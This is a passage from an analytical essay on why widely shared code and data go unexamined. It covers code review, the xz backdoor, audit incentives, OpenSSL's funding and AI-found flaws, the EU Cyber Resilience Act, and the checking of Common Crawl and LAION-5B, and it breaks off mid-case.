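Many small changes contain no bugs, so that share is less damning than it sounds. If it held for the roughly 20,000 changes Google's developers make each working day, reviewers would catch about 900 bugs a day, though 44 replies are too few to support that estimate. Finding bugs was also a secondary purpose of code review at Google. One of the company's first employees, who introduced the practice there, told Sadowski that he mainly wanted code other developers could understand.

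*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, a study at Microsoft, supports this. It classified hundreds of review comments and found that fewer concerned defects than developers expected, although finding defects was their main reason for reviewing. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a different Microsoft study for the harsher claim that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. But that paper argues for replacing human inspection with AI agents, so its choice of evidence may be biased.

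### What a reviewer of a change does not see

A reviewer with 24 new lines to approve has little reason to reread the thousands of old lines around them. When Henson accepted the second heartbeat patch, for example, the code with the missing length check was already old.

Modules can also depend on each other's behaviour in ways that are not visible in any single change. Suppose one module limits file names to 255 characters, and a second module sets aside only that much memory for each name. Years later, a programmer lets the first module accept longer names. The new code is correct in itself, but it breaks the second module, which does not appear in the change.

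Auditors have found serious flaws in how components interact. Aniszczyk and Lejano (2023) summarise a 2022 audit of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across clusters of machines. The audit found weaknesses in how Kubernetes components verified one another's identity, which could let a well-placed attacker take control of a whole cluster.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A product with 50 components needs 50 component reviews, but it has

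50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225

pairs of components that might interact. A 51st component would add one review and 50 pairs. This exaggerates the work, since most pairs have nothing to do with each other. If each component directly uses four others, there are at most 200 direct connections to check. However, components that run inside the same program usually share its memory, so one can interfere with another that never calls on it.

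### The xz backdoor

Reviewers read source code, but users run a product assembled from it. In 2024 an attacker exploited that difference in xz, a compression program that Linux distributions (complete operating systems built from Linux and thousands of other components) rely on. xz's maintainers kept its source in a public repository and also issued release archives, from which distributions built their packages.

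Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that logins were using a lot of processing power on machines running a development version of Debian. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, writes that a maintainer using the name Jia Tan had inserted it over three years, and that it let an attacker run code remotely on affected machines.

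One essential piece of the backdoor was only in the release archives. Most of the rest was in the public repository, disguised as sample files for testing. Someone who read the program's published source would have found what looked like a sound compression program, even though the assembled release contained the backdoor.

The login software, OpenSSH, did not use xz directly. Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with another component, which depended on xz's library. The dangerous combination therefore existed only in the systems those distributions assembled, and OpenSSH's reviewers could not have found it in their code. Jonathan Corbet, who edits a Linux news site, suggested that Debian was easier to get into because nobody there was specifically responsible for xz. People who normally focused on other things updated it now and then.

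Comparing the release archives with the repository might have exposed the tampering. But Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, explains that archives normally contain many generated files that the repository lacks, so anyone comparing the two has to go through a long list of harmless differences. He calls this "hard and boring work for humans" and wants to automate it. Malka similarly proposes building the program from both the archive and the public source and checking that the results match. Both checks are well defined, but somebody first had to realise that the step from source to release needed checking.

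xz is an unusual case because the attacker could choose a place where few people looked. Accidental flaws are not placed so cleverly, so the case does not show how many of them arise during assembly. The discovery also owed something to chance. Freund described himself as "not a security researcher", and a backdoor that slowed logins less might not have attracted his attention. He caught it before most distributions had included the affected versions in a finished release.

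### Paying for work that has an end

A sponsor who commissions an audit has to specify the work and later check that it was done, which is easiest when the task has limits. In February 2026, six auditors from 7ASecurity (2026) began work on KEDA, a tool that adjusts how much computing capacity a program gets on Kubernetes. They divided the audit into five work packages, each covering particular functions. The security firm Quarkslab (2025), reporting on a ten-day assessment for the PHP Foundation, states that its results apply to the agreed scope and the time available. OpenSSL's customers also bought specific deliverables, but these did not include an audit.

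An auditor hired to "understand how the whole system could fail" has no obvious point at which to stop. The organisers of the first Kubernetes audit, in 2019, write in Help Net Security's *Kubernetes security matures* that no number of person-months would have allowed a complete review in one go. They chose work that would make the next audit quicker and better, such as a threat model (an account of who might attack the system, and where).

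The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when one person has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Applied to auditing, their model works as follows. An auditor spends time t₁ on understanding how the parts fit together and t₂ on checking a list of components. The sponsor cannot measure the first task, but she receives a report x on the second, such as the number of components checked, which may contain some error. She pays

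αx + β,

where β is a fixed fee and α is the rate of a bonus for measured work. The auditor's effort costs him C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on his total time. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, because they find some satisfaction in it.

If α is zero, the auditor does not mind how he divides that amount of work, so he is willing to follow the sponsor's instructions. If α is positive, time spent understanding the whole earns no bonus, so he spends all his time on the list. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the sponsor should pay no bonus.

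For example, suppose the auditor will work 20 days for a fixed fee, and the audit's value is t₁ × t₂. If he is told to split his time equally, the value is 10 × 10 = 100. A bonus for each component might persuade him to work 25 days, but he would spend them all on components, so the value would be 0 × 25 = 0.

Real component checks are useful even if nobody studies the whole system, so that example is too extreme. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general result is that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. They use it to explain why home renovation contracts rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are a nuisance. With a bonus, the builder could hurry by neglecting details that the homeowner can't measure.

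The model only partly fits paid audits, because a contract for a set number of days is close to the fixed fee that the model implies is best. Bug bounties, which pay for each flaw, are a better example of the distortion. But auditing firms also want further contracts, and sponsors must justify the expense to their donors. Both will find it easier to point to components covered and flaws found than to a better understanding of the system. This extension of the model is plausible, but Holmstrom and Milgrom did not test it on auditors.

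Their theory also suggests a remedy, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. A sponsor could hire a firm to check the listed components and pay a researcher a salary to study how they fit together. The researcher could then spend a month on a question that leads nowhere without losing a bonus.

### What OSTIF's audits cover

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) is a small non-profit that arranges audits on behalf of sponsors. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* puts the money for open-source security that year at $2.8 million and lists 24 published audits. The audits produced 231 findings with security impact: 16 critical or high in severity, 34 medium and 181 low or informational. Developers fixed all 50 findings of medium severity or higher and 80 percent of the rest. The total comes to $56,000 for each of those 50 findings, but the money also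 paid for other work, such as improved fuzzing.

The audits varied considerably in scope. The table draws examples from the annual report, OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2026) and an OSTIF report (2026) on audits that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded in 2024 and 2025. A project's main branch is the current official version of its code.

| Project | What the auditors examined | Most serious findings |
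|---|---|---|
| Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites | Main branch | 1 high |
| KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines on Kubernetes | Main branch | 1 high, 7 medium |
| Logback, a logging library | Main branch | 1 critical, 1 medium |
| curl | Components for HTTP/3, a newer web protocol | 2 informational |
| Istio, which manages traffic between programs | One component, ztunnel | 1 medium |
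| Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network | Peer-to-peer interface and the components it affects | 2 low |
| Kubernetes | Popular non-core components | Not yet published when OSTIF reported |

So some sponsors do pay for audits of whole projects. But a scope of "main branch" only sets where auditors may look, and they may still examine some parts much more closely than others. In the audit of GNU libmicrohttpd2, a web server library with that scope, the fuzzing tools that the auditors built reached 35 percent of the code. However, several of these audits included a threat model, which requires some thought about the system as a whole and which a sponsor can request as a deliverable.

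Bitcoin Core shows why a sponsor might choose a narrower scope. Quarkslab's *Bitcoin Core audit* describes 100 person-days of work on software with more than 46,000 recorded changes over 16 years. No outside firm had publicly audited it before. Because the code was so large and time was limited, Quarkslab and the sponsor, Brink, agreed to concentrate on the peer-to-peer layer, through which the software exchanges messages with unknown computers.

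That was a sensible use of the money. Suppose four-fifths of the flaws an outsider could exploit are in one-fifth of the code. Auditors who spread 100 days evenly across the code would spend only 20 days on that fifth. PHP's auditors faced the same choice. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) attributes the audit's limited scope to its budget. DevClass' *PHP security audit of critical code reveals flaws, fixed in new release* lists the parts the auditors chose, including the handling of passwords and incoming web requests.

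A narrow scope can still exclude useful work. Quarkslab left out Fuzzamoto, a testing tool that Brink was already developing, but called it probably the most valuable way to find deeper and more complex bugs. Brink reports that the tool has since found serious bugs that no existing test would have caught.

A series of narrow audits can eventually cover much of a large system. The organisers selected eight components for the 2019 threat model of Kubernetes, according to CNCF's *Open sourcing the Kubernetes security audit* (2019). The 2022 audit covered a similar list of components and everything that had changed since the previous audit, and the latest audit moved on to non-core components. Each audit can still miss an interaction between a part within its scope and a part outside it. The 2022 organisers allowed for one such interaction. They excluded flaws in the separate programs that run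 containers (isolated packages of software) unless Kubernetes had caused the problem by setting up a container wrongly. Some flaws found in 2019 were still unfixed in 2022, so a wider scope would have given the maintainers even more to repair.

AI may make broad audits cheaper. In CNCF's *Inspektor Gadget results from the first security audit* (2026), two researchers used AI-assisted review to cover more of a Kubernetes monitoring tool than they could by hand. But Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that AI assistance led reviewers of code changes to raise more minor issues without increasing the number of serious ones. AI scans of existing code have done better, as with curl.

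### Two kinds of whole

Free riding is more likely to discourage an audit of a whole system when many organisations use that same system. A bank that builds its payment system from 200 components is probably the only organisation running that exact combination. The bank would therefore get nearly all the benefit of an audit of how the components interact, because other companies gain only if the auditor happens to find a flaw in a component they share. If the audit would save the bank more than it costs, the bank has good reason to pay for it, since anyone else is unlikely to do so.

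Companies do have such combinations examined to some extent. Alger (2025), in *Open source software vulnerabilities found in 86% of codebases*, reports on 1,658 examinations of 965 commercial codebases by the security company Black Duck. But the 86% refers to codebases with vulnerable open-source components, and a list of those components does not show how the parts work together. A company may neglect to analyze this because the value of the analysis is hard to measure, or because customers would bear most of the losses.

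Kubernetes, like an AI model on which many companies build products, is a single large artefact that many organisations share. A published audit of Kubernetes is a public good, so sponsors face free riding as well as the difficulty of specifying the work. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body that supports Kubernetes and related projects, deals with part of this problem by paying for audits from a common fund. It also requires a project to complete a successful audit before reaching "Graduated" status, its highest maturity level, which gives developers a private reason to cooperate. OSTIF has now audited 48 percent of CNCF's projects.

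Like the bank's payment system, a Linux distribution is a combination of components, but many organisations run the same one. The route from xz to OpenSSH was part of what they shared. Any company using an affected distribution would have benefited from an audit of it, and each could have left the others to pay for it.

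## Whether money, legal duty or difficulty explains what stays unexamined

After Heartbleed, OpenSSL gradually got the staff Steve Marquess had asked for, at least half a dozen people working full time. Many of the library's old flaws still stayed hidden until 2025 or 2026, and outsiders found most of those. This suggests that a shortage of money was not the main reason nobody had examined the library thoroughly.

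### What the new money bought

In 2014 the Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports open-source projects, started the Core Infrastructure Initiative to collect money from organisations. According to OpenSSL, the Initiative paid for two people to work on the library full time for three years and for a security audit. The developers were grateful but saw this as a short-term measure, so they looked for income of their own.

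Contracts for particular features did not bring OpenSSL a steady income. Sponsors helped pay for hardware, but their contributions were too small and unpredictable to cover salaries. Support contracts have been the main source of income since 2020. By 2023 OpenSSL had just over 70 of them, which paid for eight full-time consultants, including managers and administrators. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026), the project's commercial arm, reported 21 staff for 2025. All its revenue came from support contracts, and it nearly broke even.

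Support succeeds where donations failed because the Corporation can withhold it from companies that don't pay. Those companies get no help from its engineers and may also miss some fixes. When OpenSSL fixed twelve vulnerabilities in January 2026, it offered the fixes for two old versions, 1.0.2 and 1.1.1, only to premium support customers. Other companies buy a contract so that they can sell products under a copy of OpenSSL's FIPS certificate that carries their own name.

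OpenSSL's support contracts pay engineers who also maintain the free versions, so everyone benefits. But the services OpenSSL lists as reasons to buy a contract don't include searching for unknown flaws. When customers decide whether to renew (86 percent did in 2025), they know how quickly the engineers answered their questions but can't know how many flaws remain undiscovered.

Donors paid for the audits. After the Initiative's audit, the Alpha-Omega fund paid for another in 2023 (OpenSSL, 2024). The OpenSSL Foundation (2024), the project's non-profit arm, listed that gift in its first annual report and thanked seven sponsors, including Bloomberg, Microsoft and Mercedes-Benz, for helping it hire more staff. OpenSSL's finances therefore look much as the theory of public goods would predict, with customers paying for a service that only they receive and published audits depending on gifts.

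### Nine weeks of auditing

*OpenSSL Security Assessment* (Ammann, Dahlgren and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 audit, which OSTIF arranged. Four consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits did nine weeks' work between them. They concentrated on eight cryptographic methods new in version 3 and its new system of "providers", which lets users swap one implementation of a method for another. They judged the library to be well tested and defensively written, and reported four problems of medium severity, six of low severity and 13 that were informational. OpenSSL considered none of them serious enough for an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

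The auditors also reported that they had left more than a dozen ciphers unreviewed and had run out of time to follow random number generation from beginning to end. They thought it unrealistic to read all of OpenSSL's main programming interface by hand. Kamp had counted more than half a million lines of code in 2014. To read that many in nine 40-hour weeks, the auditors would have had to read about 1,400 lines an hour.

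Other projects have even less. The 2025 annual report of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group to which Alpha-Omega belongs, records $5.8 million spent on 14 critical projects and more than 60 audits and similar engagements. The group also runs a tool that scores 500,000 projects each month by how critical they are. Most of those don't need a professional audit, but even if only one in a hundred did, auditing each of them once would take more than eighty years at 60 a year.

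### Flaws that outlasted the funding

AISLE, a security start-up, began searching OpenSSL with an AI system in August 2025. On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL announced twelve vulnerabilities, and AISLE said it had found them all. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE's researchers with all twelve. For one flaw, it also credits a researcher at another company, Metadust, who reported it independently 33 days after AISLE did. OpenSSL rated one flaw High, one Moderate and ten Low.

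The flaws' ages are harder to confirm. AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* dates three of them to between 1998 and 2000 and traces one of those to SSLeay, OpenSSL's predecessor. OpenSSL gives no such dates but lists the versions each flaw affects, as far back as 1.0.2.

| Oldest version listed as affected | Year that version came out | Flaws | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.2 | 2015 | 3 | All Low |
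| 1.1.1 | 2018 | 4 | All Low |
| 3.0 or later | 2021 or later | 5 | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 3 Low |

Three flaws were therefore at least ten years old when AISLE reported them, including the one it traces to SSLeay. This is consistent with AISLE's account but doesn't prove it. The two most serious flaws were in newer code, which the developers wrote after support contracts had become their main income, so better funding had paid for more code as well as more maintenance.

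Later in 2026, researchers found more serious flaws in the old code. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* has 65 entries dated between January and 17 November, including the twelve from January. Seventeen of them go back at least to version 1.0.2, and OpenSSL rated two of those High. One, announced in June, could crash a program that checks a signed message, or possibly let an attacker run code. The other, announced in September, could make OpenSSL send stray contents of its memory to the other end of a connection, as Heartbleed had. Another 40 affect only version 3.0 or later, and 14 of those concern QUIC, a transport protocol that OpenSSL has supported only since version 3.2.

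stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library*, which counts slightly differently, gives three vulnerabilities for 2020, 18 for 2025 and 68 for 2026 by the middle of November. The code can't have become nearly four times worse in a year, especially as many of the flaws were already old. People were searching it much harder.

### Whether anyone had looked there

These discoveries show that OpenSSL's better funding was not enough, but not that money spent on auditing is wasted, because the 2023 audit covered almost none of the code in question. Four of the twelve January flaws are in features added after version 3.1.2, which the auditors examined. The other eight are in components that Ammann and colleagues do not list among those they reviewed, such as the code for several formats of encrypted or signed files. One of the eight concerns OCB, a mode of the AES cipher in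 a group they explicitly list as unreviewed.

AISLE, by contrast, says that teams including Google's had audited OpenSSL extensively for over two decades, and that automated testing had used millions of hours of computer time. Schneier (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. AISLE sells security software, so it has an interest in describing OpenSSL as well audited. Both descriptions may still be true, since auditors can skip the same rarely used file for twenty years.

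AISLE searched OpenSSL because it wanted a demanding test for its system, and OpenSSL's maintainers are reluctant to accept a report as a genuine vulnerability. Users got the repairs free, but AISLE got a public demonstration of its product, a benefit its competitors could not share. Free riding is less of an obstacle when the searcher has something of its own to gain. Tomas Mraz, OpenSSL's chief technology officer, told AISLE (2026) that independent research is one of the most important sources of the library's security. If he is right, much of that security depends on whether outsiders happen to find OpenSSL a useful target.

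### Two ways for a flaw to be hard to find

Some of the oldest January flaws are not very subtle, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) takes the flaws' age as a sign of how difficult subtle defects are to identify. One of these old flaws is a function that reads a value without first checking its type, and another is a function that doesn't check whether a value is there. As with Heartbleed's missing length check, someone who read those lines while asking what a hostile sender could do might well have noticed the problem.

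Few people had reason to read the code around any of these flaws. The first is in the code that handles PKCS#7, an old format for signed messages that the OpenSSL project calls legacy. The third flaw that goes back to version 1.0.2 is in a component that gathers output into whole lines. OpenSSL's ordinary TLS connections don't use this component by default, and its command-line tools typically use it only on VMS, an operating system from the 1970s.

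The flaw from September 2026 is hard to see in a stronger sense. It arises in DTLS as follows:

1. OpenSSL starts to send a long message, and pauses partway through because the network can't accept any more.
2. A timer runs out, so OpenSSL decides to resend an earlier message.
3. It prepares the earlier message in the same area of memory, but it keeps the position that the paused message had reached.
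4. It therefore starts reading from the middle instead of the beginning, and may continue past the end of that area and send whatever lies beyond.

Pausing and resending are both sensible, and a reviewer could read the code for each without noticing that they share a position marker. Ordinary tests would also miss the problem unless the network stalled at the wrong moment.

Auditors can also read the right code and miss a flaw in it. Ammann and colleagues report comparing a new cipher mode called SIV with its specification. SIV attaches a tag to each message, and the receiver recalculates the tag to check that nobody has altered the message. In June 2026 OpenSSL announced that its software did not recalculate the tag when the encrypted part of the message was empty, so an attacker could forge such messages in some circumstances. The flaw affects version 3.0 and later, so the auditors presumably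 read a version that contained it. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low because few programs use SIV in a way that exposes them, but it is the clearest case here of a flaw that survived because skilled auditors missed it.

Even very old flaws don't require a special explanation. Alexopoulos and colleagues had found that OpenSSL's vulnerabilities last about seven years on average and disappear at a roughly constant rate. At that rate, the share still present after 25 years would be

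e^(−25/7) ≈ 0.028,

or nearly 3 in 100. If the code of 2000 contained about a hundred vulnerabilities, one would expect three to be left. The true average is probably longer than seven years, which would leave more survivors.

Some flaws may not be worth finding. Ten of the twelve January flaws were of low severity, and for several of them the OpenSSL project could identify almost no programs that an attacker could harm. A sensible auditor with nine weeks would leave such code until last. This doesn't excuse the neglect of the two old flaws rated High, but nobody could have known in advance which neglected files contained them.

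### Poor code and company-owned code

The programmers who started LibreSSL blamed the condition of OpenSSL's code and the habits of its developers. They came from OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, and one of their main complaints was about memory. OpenSSL kept blocks of memory it had finished with in its own store and reused them, instead of returning them to the operating system. This interfered with OpenBSD's safeguards, which can expose mistakes by crashing a program when it reads memory it shouldn't. In April 2014 the OpenBSD developer Ted Unangst tried turning the store off, and OpenSSL stopped working because a separate bug, reported years earlier, depended on getting the same block back.

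On this account, capable people avoid a messy library because reading it is unpleasant and reporting bugs seems pointless, and more money would not attract them unless it also paid for tidying the code. Some later evidence supports this. Ammann and colleagues found that OpenSSL's internal functions still often lacked documentation, which leaves reviewers "guessing as to which security properties are expected to hold". They also found that the code mixed different types of whole number in ways that make mistakes more likely, though they found no resulting vulnerability.

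A reader commenting on AISLE's article made the same diagnosis and mentioned a report that none of the twelve January flaws affects BoringSSL, Google's own version of OpenSSL. This evidence is second-hand. If it is correct, Google's engineers may have written better code, or they may have removed the features that contained the flaws. It is also hard to separate poor code from poor funding, since Kamp thought a lack of money had caused the poor code.

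Companies with plenty of money have made similar mistakes in code they own. In February 2014 Apple fixed a flaw in its own TLS software caused by one duplicated line, "goto fail". The extra line made the program skip the check of a server's signature, so an attacker on the same network could impersonate a secure website. In November 2014 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Schannel, the TLS software in Windows, that could let an attacker run code on a machine by sending it specially made data. The flaw affected every version of Windows that Microsoft then supported.

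Neither Apple nor Microsoft could free ride on anyone else's audit of the flawed code. Apple published the source of its TLS software, so outsiders could have read it, but its own engineers were plainly responsible for it. These cases show that sharing is not the only reason code goes unexamined. They are less useful for explaining OpenSSL, because two libraries can have similar flaws for different reasons. Much of the harm from Apple's and Microsoft's flaws would also have fallen on their customers, which weakens the incentive to look for flaws, whether or not the code is shared.

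### What simultaneous discoveries show

Heartbleed's own history is a reply to those who think the flaw was simply hard to see. It had been in released versions for 737 days when Neel Mehta discovered it, and Codenomicon discovered it independently 12 days later. If discoveries happened at random, at an average of one every 737 days, the chance of a second within 12 days of the first would be

1 − e^(−12/737) ≈ 0.016,

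or 1.6 percent.

A coincidence that unlikely suggests that something had changed by the spring of 2014. Probably more people were looking, since the faulty function was the same as before and no easier to read. Apple's flaw had become public a month before Mehta's discovery, and it may have prompted people to examine other TLS software. One case is weak evidence, since people remember coincidences and forget flaws that only one person found. But Mehta found the bug by reading the code line by line, which anyone with his skill could have done in 2012. Lack of effort is therefore a better explanation than difficulty for why Heartbleed went unnoticed.

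The same argument is weaker for flaws found more recently. In April 2026 OpenSSL added a missing check to its code for encrypted messages. The flaw dates back to at least version 1.0.2. OpenSSL credits four individual researchers, a team at AISLE and a team at the Chinese company Tencent. No one had reported the flaw in more than ten years, and then six parties found it at about the same time. More people may have been looking, as in 2014, but better tools may also have made the flaw easier to find.

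Difficulty is a better explanation for some weaknesses in cryptographic methods themselves. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and many of its uses are safe only if nobody can produce two files with the same fingerprint. Ronald Rivest published the hash function MD5 in 1992. Cryptographers found partial weaknesses within a few years, but nobody produced two inputs with the same MD5 fingerprint until Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues did in 2004. Another hash function, SHA-1, dates from 1995, and researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first matching pair in 2017. Even a perfect audit of the code implementing these methods would not have revealed such weaknesses.

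Cryptographers have good reason to attack widely used algorithms, since breaking one can make an academic's reputation and governments employ specialists to try. Years of such attempts on MD5 and SHA-1 had failed, so difficulty explains the delay in breaking them much better than free riding or a lack of attention does.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Even with more money and better tools, each company still decides for itself whether to examine the code it uses. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of that examination a legal duty. It applies to most hardware and software products sold in the EU (cars have separate rules) and puts most of the responsibility on the manufacturer, meaning whoever sells the product under its own name. A company that builds libcurl into a home router cannot shift that responsibility to the curl project if something goes wrong.

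Under the Act, manufacturers must assess a product's security risks and may not sell it with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must test and review its security regularly, and fix vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years. They must also exercise "due diligence" over components they get from others, including free open-source ones. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in such a component must tell its maintainers and share any fix it has written. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

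Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a repair or workaround becoming available. They must also report severe security incidents that affect their products.

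Volunteers who publish code without making a business of it have no such duties. The Act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as non-profit foundations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking these rules.

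The Act mainly addresses the problem that the people who could prevent a flaw are not the ones who suffer from it. In the earlier example, a firm would not buy a $500,000 audit because only $400,000 of the potential losses were its own. If skipping the audit also exposed the firm to $150,000 in expected fines, its stake would rise to $550,000 and it would buy the audit. The Act should also reduce diffusion of responsibility, because each product has a manufacturer who must answer for all of it. The duty to pass on repairs would make it harder for companies to fix their own copies without telling anyone.

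The Act does less about free riding. Ten thousand manufacturers may use the same library, and each would still prefer that another paid to have it audited. Due diligence also doesn't have to include an audit. The Act's preamble suggests steps such as checking that a component gets regular security updates and that public databases list no vulnerabilities in it. A manufacturer can do both without reading the source code. In early 2014, searching those databases would not have revealed the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, because nobody had yet reported it. The preamble also mentions additional security tests, but the amount of work depends on the risk.

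The reporting duty that already applies would not have exposed Heartbleed sooner either, because it covers only vulnerabilities that a manufacturer knows attackers are using. It could even discourage some companies from looking closely, since they don't have to report what they don't know about. The Act would also not cover many of Heartbleed's victims, because a company that only runs a website is not selling a product. The Act does provide for voluntary programmes to certify the security of open-source software. These would let many manufacturers rely on one examination, but somebody would have to pay for it.

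It is too early to tell whether manufacturers will commission more audits. The Open Source Security Foundation counted more than 5,700 people enrolled in its course on the Act by the end of 2025, so developers have at least noticed the law.

The table compares what each explanation predicts with what has happened since 2014.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Too little money | Better funding brings old flaws to light | OpenSSL's paid staff grew, yet 17 flaws dating from 2015 or earlier remained unrepaired until 2026 |
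| Free riding | Companies buy services for themselves, and audits depend on donors or on searchers with a private motive | Support contracts paid for staff, donors paid for audits, and AISLE searched to test its product |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Flaws last where nobody in particular has the job of looking | Several lasted in little-used code, but no one has studied whether potential reviewers were leaving it to others |
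| Popularity inference | People don't check a library because it is famous | No direct test. AISLE searched OpenSSL partly because it was famous |
| Difficulty | Skilled people read the faulty code and miss the flaw | This probably happened with SIV, but two teams found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other |
| Poor code | Cleaner versions of the same library have fewer flaws | A second-hand report that BoringSSL escaped the January flaws, possibly because it has fewer features |
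| Shared ownership | Companies avoid such flaws in code that they own | Apple and Microsoft both had serious flaws in their own TLS software in 2014 |
| Losses that fall on others | Manufacturers examine components once the law makes them responsible | Unknown, since most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties begin in December 2027 |

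## Who examines shared AI datasets and benchmarks

Developers of language models need far more text than they could write or buy, so most of them start with pages copied from the web. Many get these pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007. Its software copies web pages automatically, and about once a month the organization publishes the copies for anyone to download. According to Common Crawl, the August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages.

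Among AI datasets, the Common Crawl archive is probably the closest parallel to OpenSSL. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on some version of the archive. Common Crawl supplied more than 80 percent of the training text for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT.

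### Who pays for Common Crawl and who checks it

For many years Common Crawl had one employee. It had three when Baack studied it in 2023 and now reports about 18. Card went through Common Crawl's tax filings for *Financing Common Crawl* and found that Elbaz's foundation gave about $4 million between 2007 and 2022. Microsoft gave $155,000, and the filings show no other contributions. Amazon has also stored the data for free since 2012.

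AI companies began donating to Common Crawl after their products had become famous. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, which summarises an investigation by The Atlantic. Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's director, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that donations from AI companies and others cover only "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". That may be true now that running the archive costs millions of dollars, but it was not true in 2023, when the two gifts would have covered five-sixths of the foundation's $600,149 in spending (Cause IQ, *Commoncrawl Foundation*).

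Common Crawl does not see checking the content of pages as its job. Its director told Baack that it was "up to the downstream user to do content classification", because a page that one user would delete may be what another wants to study. Researchers who measure hate speech, for example, need an archive that includes it. Staff intervene manually only against spam, which can trap the crawler in junk pages.

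Most downstream users don't check much either. Baack found that they usually train on a filtered version someone else made. Google's version, C4, leaves out pages containing any word on a list of obscenities. The filter removed harmless pages from gay and transgender communities but left thousands of machine-translated Japanese patents. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, made another version by keeping pages that resembled those Reddit users had recommended. The makers of these filters were mostly building models of their own, and they did not update the filters when critics found faults.

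Common Crawl leaves the checking to model developers, and most developers leave it to whoever made the filter. This looks like diffusion of responsibility, although Common Crawl has said openly that it does not check. Some developers may infer from a filter's popularity that someone has examined the result. But BigScience, an international project to build an open model, included a filtered version of the archive partly because leaving it out might have made its model hard to compare with earlier ones.

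### Where the comparison with OpenSSL fails

The heartbeat specification stated what OpenSSL should do with a false length, so an auditor could compare the code with the rule. No such specification exists for a copy of the web such as Common Crawl, so its auditors would first have to decide what counts as a flaw, and for which use.

Datasets are also harder to repair than code. OpenSSL fixed Heartbleed with a few lines that everyone could install. Skrenta explains that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication, so it leaves unwanted pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. Even if it could delete a page, other people's filtered versions would still contain it, and models already trained on it would be unaffected. Audits also go out of date quickly because Common Crawl adds two billion pages each month, about half of them from new addresses.

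At least one company has examined a whole crawl, though. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security used 20 servers to scan all 2.67 billion pages of the December 2024 crawl for passwords and access keys that people had published by mistake. The company tested whether they still worked and found 11,908 that did, on 2.76 million pages. Truffle Security makes the scanning tool, so the project was good advertising, much as AISLE's search of OpenSSL was. Although the scan covered every page, it looked only for exposed passwords and keys.

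### The LAION-5B case

LAION, a German nonprofit, used Common Crawl to make a dataset for training image models. It collected the addresses of images and the captions website owners had written for them, then used software to discard captions that did not match their images. LAION-5B, released in 2022, lists 5.85 billion images but does not contain them, so users download them from the original websites.

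The *Datasheet for LAION-5B dataset* presents LAION-5B as an open alternative to the private collections of a few institutions. The open dataset closest in size had 100 million images and videos. The start-up Stability AI helped pay for LAION-5B, and developers used parts of it to train the popular image generator Stable Diffusion.

LAION knew that its datasets might include links to child sexual abuse images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a 2021 message in which LAION's lead engineer wrote that the team had tried to remove such links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 a user reported a suspicious caption to Hugging Face, a website that distributed the dataset. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway.

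The AI researcher Alex Champandard found another such caption and alerted the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies the misuse of technology. David Thiel, the group's chief technologist, described the work to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Thiel first checked a sample with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and found no matches.

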